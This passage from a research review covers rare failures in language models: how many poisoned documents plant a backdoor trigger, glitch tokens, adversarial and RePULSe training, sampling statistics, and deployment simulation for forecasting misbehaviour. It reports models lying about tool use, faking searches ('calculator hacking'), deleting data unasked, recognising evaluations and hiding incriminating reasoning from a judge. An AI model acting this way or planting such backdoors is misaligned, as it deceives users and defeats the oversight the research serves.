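Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of dilution from that of model size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so in the main comparison their efficiency could have made up for the dilution. With model size held fixed, the number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

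They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Whether the model learned to switch depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had been trained on so far, but it needed more in total when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates, so ten poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than ten spread over several.

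The pattern also held in post-training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and mixed these examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones. Increasing the harmless data a hundredfold made little difference to the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

For rare behaviours, the most useful result may be that 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the response. The exposure calculation gives the chance that a trigger appears in training at least once, but a model may learn very little from one exposure. If correcting a response took as many exposures as planting this one, about 250, a trigger with a rate of one in 10 million would need about 2.5 billion training episodes. The true number could be much lower, because the model often already gives the right response in other contexts. It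 could also be higher, because each poisoned document supplied hundreds of tokens to learn from, whereas a reinforcement learning episode may supply only one reward.

The share of poisoned data still matters for other kinds of damage, such as the loss of quality on clean text, where every corrupted passage competes with good ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this loss to the fraction of corrupted tokens. The relationship changes with the model's size and how long it has trained.

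Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Once the language-switching attack was succeeding almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, in ways they could not explain. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

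*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that planted comments in public discussions to favour one of two named entities. When these comments made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. After post-training on example answers, the difference fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect remained after post-training.

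In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, the attack worked better as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, with no sign of levelling off. Hubinger and colleagues had also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. The results may differ because the attackers planted different things. A general preference probably relies on weights that post-training changes anyway, while a fixed response to a fixed string can stay inactive throughout post-training and so escape change. Nobody has yet tested the string attack on models as large as the leading ones, or with a response that adapts to circumstances.

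### Tokens that training left out

Some triggers arise without being planted, because the training data contains too little of something. The clearest examples are tokens in a model's vocabulary that hardly ever occur in its training data. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes the vocabulary before training, usually based on a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but rare in the training data, the model gets a token it never learns to use. The most famous of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. A model asked to repeat one may write something unrelated.

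Programming code gives the clearest example of how a string can be common in one collection and rare in another. A name that one project uses thousands of times can get its own token even if nobody else writes it. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined under-trained tokens in three coding models and found that 44% of those in StarCoder2 came from variable names and parts of names. It argues that developers could avoid many such tokens by stopping the tokenizer from overfitting to a few large code repositories.

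Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find these tokens. If a model has a separate input table, they looked for unusually short rows, because weight decay shrinks the rows of tokens absent from the training data. If a model uses one table for both input and output, they looked for rows that pointed in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make any normal token the obvious continuation. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

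Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary failed this test. For one open model, OLMo v1.7, the scores were closely related to the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the training data, across ten orders of magnitude. When the researchers tested every eligible token in that model, 191 of 49,575 failed.

Their results also contain something close to a controlled experiment, because different developers have reused the same vocabularies with different training data.

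| Vocabulary | Model | Separate input table | Under-trained tokens confirmed, of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Yes | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Yes | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Yes | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | No | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Yes | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Yes | 200 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same text they trained it on, and almost every token was usable. OLMo has the same vocabulary but different training data, and it had about 18 times as many unusable tokens. Models with GPT-2's vocabulary show a similar pattern, but training data may not be the only cause there, because GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output embeddings, which protects against near-zero rows.

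Other evidence links glitches to a lack of exposure during training. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins identified 141 glitch tokens in models with GPT-2's vocabulary. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that many of them never occur in an open collection of 9 billion tokens. Too much exposure can also distort a model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports clusters of ethically concerning words in Qwen2.5-1.5B that appear to come from over-representation in the training data.

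Newer models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in two open models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.17% of tokens failed at least one test, and in Qwen3.8-27B, 11.86% did. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. Most of this difference must come from how the two papers define a glitch token, since a model can miscount the letters of a token that it has seen many times.

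Tang and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the model unchanged and replaces each glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text. Llama, for example, may receive a word as three familiar tokens instead of one unfamiliar one. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens and harmed no normal ones. In most cases, then, the model could already handle the text and failed only when the text was encoded as the untrained token.

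Glitch tokens, which a model has rarely or never seen in training, show that missing exposure causes real faults even in models nobody has tampered with. Planted triggers cannot show this. Glitch tokens are weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because an untrained token usually makes a model confused or erratic, and lack of training alone would not make it carry out a competent plan when the token appears. Each token also has its own row of weights, which makes it unusually isolated within the model, so the results may overstate how badly a model handles rare inputs made of familiar words.

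### Rare cases among more and more common ones

The poisoning results suggest that adding clean data does little to weaken what a model has learned about a rare trigger. A November 2026 experiment on a different kind of model points to an exception. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict how colliding objects will move. The objects always look the same, but their bounciness and relative masses vary. The system first watches a demonstration video that reveals the current physical rule, then sees half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds.

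Rare rules make up 5% of the training draws in all three conditions, while the ratio of common to rare cases is 1, 4 or 16. As the ratio rises, the share of other training cases shrinks to make room. Because the total amount of training is also fixed, the system is trained on the rare rules equally often in each condition, and only the competition from the common rule grows.

For each test scene, the researchers computed two futures, one under the rule in the demonstration and one under the common rule, so that they could tell a general error from a drift towards the common rule. In their example trajectories, MaNGO, a strong existing method, followed the common rule after a collision more closely than the rare rule it had been shown. These examples show that the drift happens, but not how fast it grows with the ratio.

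The researchers' own method, RIFT, makes the influence of frequency explicit. It gives each candidate rule a cost E for how badly it explains the demonstration, and chooses the rare rule only if

E(common) − E(rare) > τ · ln(n(common) / n(rare)),

where n is the number of training exposures and τ is an adjustable setting. At ratios of 1, 4 and 16, the right-hand side is 0, 1.39τ and 2.77τ. A more common alternative therefore demands stronger evidence, even if the number of rare exposures stays the same. Setting τ to zero removes the preference without retraining. In the two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.0895 metres, against 0.1767 for MaNGO.

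This result and the poisoning result are compatible. The poisoning trigger is an unmistakable string, and nothing in the clean data teaches a different response to it. In the collision scenes, the rare and common cases look alike until the system has interpreted the demonstration. So the number of rare examples may determine whether a model learns the rare response at all, while their share of the training data may influence whether it uses that response in ambiguous situations. Many realistic triggers, such as an unusual combination of ordinary circumstances, are probably more like the collisions. But the collision result has not been tested in language models, and a case that makes up 5% of training is far more common than the behaviours that matter here.

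### Training on failures that people find

When ordinary training includes too few examples of a rare case, developers can search for more. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research on a deliberately simple task, described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model continued fan fiction stories by one sentence, and a separate classifier with 304 million weights was meant to block any continuation that injured a character. An injury that the classifier missed represented a catastrophe.

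The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds, each time replacing ordinary excerpts in the training data with an equal number of successful attacks, so that any benefit would come from the kind of data and not the amount. In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts with injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those excerpts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

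Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the original one. Their average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The injuries that the final classifier missed also tended to be less blatant. One successful attack on the original classifier made it clear that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst example in a sample of successful attacks on the final one only implied that someone's father was dead.

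The researchers could not detect any gain on ordinary inputs. They collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, the true miss rate on excerpts with an injury could lie anywhere between about one in 10,000 and one in 340. Detecting even a halving of that rate would probably have taken around a million excerpts or more.

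The original classifier did so well because the researchers set a very strict threshold, blocking any continuation that it rated at least about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This rejected roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but people still preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones in about 49% of comparisons. For this task, the strict threshold provided most of the measured reliability with little loss of quality. It would work less well where a refusal is itself a serious failure.

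Doubling the search time is also modest by the standards of rare behaviour. If contractors found failures at a steady random rate, adversarial training roughly halved the density of failures they could find. The longer search time is weaker evidence about failures they would never think of. The researchers, using different tactics, found more direct injuries than the contractors had. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of searching had missed them.

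### Training on failures that a second model finds

Human attackers look for inputs that make failure likely, so a different method is needed for an ordinary prompt that produces a bad reply once in many thousands of runs. Standard reinforcement learning corrects such a reply less as it becomes rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePULSe, a method designed to keep correcting these replies as they become rare.

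RePULSe trains two models at once. The main model learns from its own replies in the usual way. The second, called the proposal, learns to produce the main model's bad replies. Its target is the distribution

target(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · e^(−β · r(x, y)),

where P(y | x) is the main model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the preference for low rewards. With β equal to 1, a reply with a reward of −5 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one with a reward of 5. The factor P(y | x) keeps the search on replies that the main model might really give, rather than on nonsense that happens to score badly.

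At each step, the program draws replies from the proposal and reweights them to match the target more closely. It then lowers the main model's log-probability of those replies. The full loss is

ordinary reinforcement learning loss + α · (average of log P(y | x) over the target),

where α sets how much weight the bad replies receive.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this in a setting where they could calculate the probability of failure exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and counted a continuation as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the probability of a bad continuation quickly at first and then made little further progress, much as the toy model predicts. RePULSe continued to lower it and reached a far lower probability than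 either, while average reward was nearly identical for all the methods.

The more realistic tests used SmolLM-135M, with replies of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B, with replies of up to 100. The researchers trained both on 20,000 prompts, some of them harmful requests. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model, on a scale of roughly −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger, on a scale of roughly −10 to 10. They chose these thresholds by reading examples, and set them low to avoid flagging harmless nonsense, accepting that they would miss some undesirable replies.

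Here, reducing bad replies traded off against average performance. The training objective was the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common way to keep replies fluent. Once a model maximises this objective, any further cut in bad replies must lower the average. A method is therefore better if it gives up less average performance for the same level of safety. For Llama, RePULSe gave a better combination than the alternatives. For SmolLM, it did so only at the lower probabilities of a bad reply. The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values lowered the average too much, and lower ones removed fewer bad replies.

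Every method could draw the same total number of replies, which made the comparison fairly demanding for RePULSe. It used half of its replies on the proposal, so its main model received only half as many updates. When the researchers gave all methods the same number of updates, RePULSe's advantage grew. But the main comparison also favoured RePULSe in one respect, because the models had almost finished improving and extra updates helped its competitors little. In settings where training was still making progress, the standard methods did much better with their extra updates.

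The tests measured failures far more common than one in a million. Zhao and colleagues sampled 50,000 replies from each SmolLM run and 10,000 from each Llama run. Their thresholds corresponded to roughly the worst 0.01% of SmolLM replies and the worst 0.3% of Llama replies. They also attacked the trained models with a program that searches for a short string to add to a prompt. RePULSe seemed to make these attacks less successful, but they tested only ten prompts.

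RePULSe looks for bad replies to the prompts it receives and does not search for new prompts. It can lower a small elicitation probability, but it does nothing directly about the other source of rarity, a trigger missing from the prompt set. Developers could combine it with adversarial training by running it on prompts that attackers have found. Both methods also depend on the judge. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, training does not push the proposal to produce that reply or the main model to avoid it.

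Training on bad replies also requires finding some. Zhao and colleagues warn that if a model produces very few bad replies at the start, the proposal may have too little to learn from. This problem would be worst for the rarest failures. One way around it would be to train against an estimated probability of the failure, which requires no examples of it.

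## Counting failures in samples and replayed conversations

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is plain sampling. A tester draws prompts from the input distribution, runs the model on each, has a judge mark the failures and divides their number by the number of runs. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or any idea of what causes the failure. If the prompts represent real use and the judge makes no mistakes, the estimate is right on average. However, rarer failures require more runs to estimate.

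### What a count can establish

Suppose a test of n runs finds no failures. If each run fails independently with probability P, the chance of this result is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the 95% upper bound P on the failure rate is about 3/n after n runs without a failure. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be below 5%. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/n.

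Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also notes that using the upper bound as an estimate can give an unobserved side effect a higher listed frequency than it really has. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long, before interpreting a report of zero events. The same questions apply to a language model that passed its safety tests.

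If a model will be used N times and the chance of any catastrophic failure must stay below 1%, the probability of failure per use, P, must be below 0.01/N. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 ÷ (0.01/N), or 300N, test runs without a failure, so the test would have to be 300 times as large as the deployment.

If some failures do appear, the tester can estimate the rate itself. The number of failures in n runs averages nP and has a standard deviation of about √(nP), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP). Setting this equal to r gives the necessary sample size:

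n ≈ 1/(P r²).

The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how many failures the test finds. Reducing the relative error to 50% requires about four failures, and reducing it to 10% requires about a hundred, however many runs it takes to find them.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs for a relative error of 50% | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
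| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 40 million | 1 billion |

### When the judge makes mistakes

These formulas assume a perfect judge. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

flag rate = s × P + f × (1 − P).

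If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, a million outputs will contain about ten failures and produce about 1,010 flags. The raw count therefore overstates the failure rate roughly a hundredfold. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false flags grows in proportion to the sample size.

In principle, a tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for P:

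P = (flag rate − f)/(s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs whose correct labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because s − f is then close to zero.

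Even an excellent judge causes trouble when the behaviour is rare. In the example, s − f is 0.999, which is nearly perfect, but the number of flags would still vary by about 32 from one sample of a million to the next, three times the number of real failures. The tester would also need about 40 million harmless outputs with reliable labels to measure f to within half the true failure rate.

The calibration outputs must also resemble the outputs under test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a judge may make more mistakes on risky material, in which case error rates measured on a conveniently chosen set would give the wrong correction. It also shows that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of uncommon violations and understates the rate of common ones. For a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000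 harmless outputs, the estimate is too high when the true rate is below about 1% and too low when it is above. Nearly every behaviour so rare that training barely shapes it occurs far less often than 1% of the time, so this judge would overstate its rate.

An easier remedy is to have people review everything the judge flags. They can feasibly read 1,010 outputs, but not a million. Their review removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't find the failures that the judge missed.

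Judges can miss failures very often. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. The study concludes that when a judge is this insensitive, a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity s, the rule of three works with 3/(s × n) in place of 3/n. For s = 0.2, a million runs without a flag give an upper bound of 15 in a million instead of 3. If s is unknown, those runs give no bound.

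### When prompts repeat one another

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Test prompts often come in groups, such as many versions of one template or several messages from one conversation, and prompts in the same group tend to pass or fail together. Let m be the size of each group and ρ the correlation between outcomes within it, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The sample is then worth about

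n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. Suppose a tester fills in 1,000 templates in 100 ways each. If the outcome depends only on the template, ρ is 1 and the 100,000 prompts are worth 1,000. With no failures, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 100,000. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the sample is worth about 9,200 prompts.

Sampling several replies to each prompt has a similar effect, because the extra replies add no new triggers. With a million replies to 100,000 prompts, a rare trigger still has only 100,000 chances to appear.

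Repeated prompts in a sample can be representative, since real users repeat one another too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. In 3% of them, the user had sent only a greeting. If greetings are equally common in real use, including these roughly 3,000 conversations doesn't bias the estimate of the overall failure rate. But their prompts are nearly identical, so they add almost nothing to the search for rare triggers.

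### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with many users already has a large supply of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI uses these prompts to forecast the behaviour of an unreleased model, a method they call deployment simulation.

The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model and discard everything after each chosen message. The unreleased model receives the remaining prefix and writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each listed kind, a judge with fixed instructions then labels the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the same judges grade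 a sample of its real conversations to check the forecast. The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation because longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates they found may not hold for those uses.

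They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a search. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking.

One advantage of real prefixes is that a model has little reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it which were evaluations. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore easily mislead researchers who use conventional tests. A more capable model might still find clues in the simulated conversations that GPT-5.2 missed.

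### How accurate the forecasts were

The strongest evidence concerns GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing its real failure rates, whereas their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. They registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a second set, which is the one they analyse. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

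Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are always much more common than others. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's forecasts give a correlation of about 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Predicting which failures will become more common is a harder test of the simulation. For harmful content, 13 of the observed rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them. A comparison method based on OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right for 7. Three of its six misses were ties on extremism, where it had found no unsafe answers from either model and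 so could not predict a change. With small changes included, Williams and colleagues report 20 correct directions out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts.

Some of these changes are based on very few cases. GPT-5.1 produced extremist content at a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 replies, which is about four cases in a sample of 200,000. An estimate from four cases has a relative error of about 50%, according to the sample-size formula.

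Overall, the simulation forecast the rates themselves no better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The registered comparison penalised a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation had a lower penalty than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be lower). The following rates, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the results were.

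| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Its largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change assumption, which used GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast, was too low by a factor of only about three. Without this category, the simulation would have been almost as accurate as the no-change assumption.

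Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result partly to how little many rates changed between the two models, which made the no-change assumption hard to beat. Among the 11 categories that did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. But choosing those categories favours the simulation, since the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that factor in each. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

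The simulation had a lower penalty than the challenging-prompts method in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say this should not count as confirmation, because after seeing the outcomes they found and corrected an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts method. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Both corrections made the simulation compare less favourably with the alternatives. The forecasts they had registered before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

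The same kind of judge graded the simulated and the real conversations, so any consistent error would appear in both and make them agree more closely. If the extremism judge wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000, false alarms would make up over 40% of GPT-5.4's observed rate. The comparison shows how well the simulation reproduces the rate at which the judge flags replies in production, but the true rates could differ from the flagged rates.

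### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking is also the study's best example of discovering a new misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, it found the behaviour, so they could have learned of it before release. They regard this as limited evidence because it is a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

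For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 0.003%, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. The rule of three gives a bound of about 0.0004% for a sample this size. Their bound is nearly seven times higher because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This is more realistic for an open-ended search, where a single odd reply may go unnoticed. The bound still depends on the audit detecting every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one successful detection can't establish that it does.

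### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running the model on prefixes from its own real conversations. The messages matched those in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment or from chance. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 prefixes, which isolated the effect of the messages.

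The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from the real product's, and they have since fixed this. It is encouraging that the environment caused most of these errors, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will write. But the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

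OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors roughly ten times larger. A typical forecast is therefore quite accurate, but a developer can't tell whether a particular alarming or reassuring forecast is one of the inaccurate ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

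### Models that act through tools

The environment matters most when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and contacts other services. A replay can't easily restore every file and website to its earlier state, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

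To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance.

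Tools also affect whether a model suspects a test. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspicious even in real use.

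OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge looked for serious misbehaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a 53% reduction. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, even if every flag was correct and independent of the others.

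Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without a flag put the upper bound on the rate of such actions at about 1 in 18,000, or higher if many of the tasks came from the same projects. The bound is also valid only if the judge would have detected such a plan. The judge relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

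This simulation was also easier to recognise. The judge comparing runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, though the last figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from a mixture of models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks on which neither model had shown such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from the model behaving better because it recognised a test, but the model could have recognised tests without its written reasoning showing it.

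### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The newer models wrote fresh final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

The resulting forecasts were worse but still useful. They differed from observed production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found a correlation of 0.65 with production rates. They also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the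 original chats took place long before that model existed.

WildChat worked much less well for failures that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so this kind of failure had few chances to occur.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some dishonesty harder to detect. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, with errors about three times as large.

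Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 flagging replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats might therefore give some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as excessive compliance could largely determine both rankings. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about the rare failures that Petri was designed to find.

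### Failures too rare for a replay

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, but only in proportion to the number of replays. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, as Williams and colleagues point out. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias, though this would still miss failures that appear only because of a new model's added abilities.

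## Estimating rare outputs to a fixed prompt by reweighted sampling

Testers who cannot draw enough plain samples can instead sample from a distribution in which the failure is common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. This method is called importance sampling, and people used it for rare events in finance and engineering long before language models existed. It suits language models well because anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given reply, however unlikely it is. With the prompt fixed, testers use it to estimate the elicitation probability q.

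### The estimator

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y to the prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

q = Σ P(y) · h(y), summed over all possible replies y.

Now let G(y) be the probability of the same reply under a substitute model, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by G(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

q = Σ G(y) · [P(y)/G(y)] · h(y).

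This is an average over replies drawn from the proposal. The tester therefore draws n replies from it and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/G(y).

The ratio w(y) is the reply's weight. If the proposal produces a failing reply 10,000 times as often as the original model would, each appearance of that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

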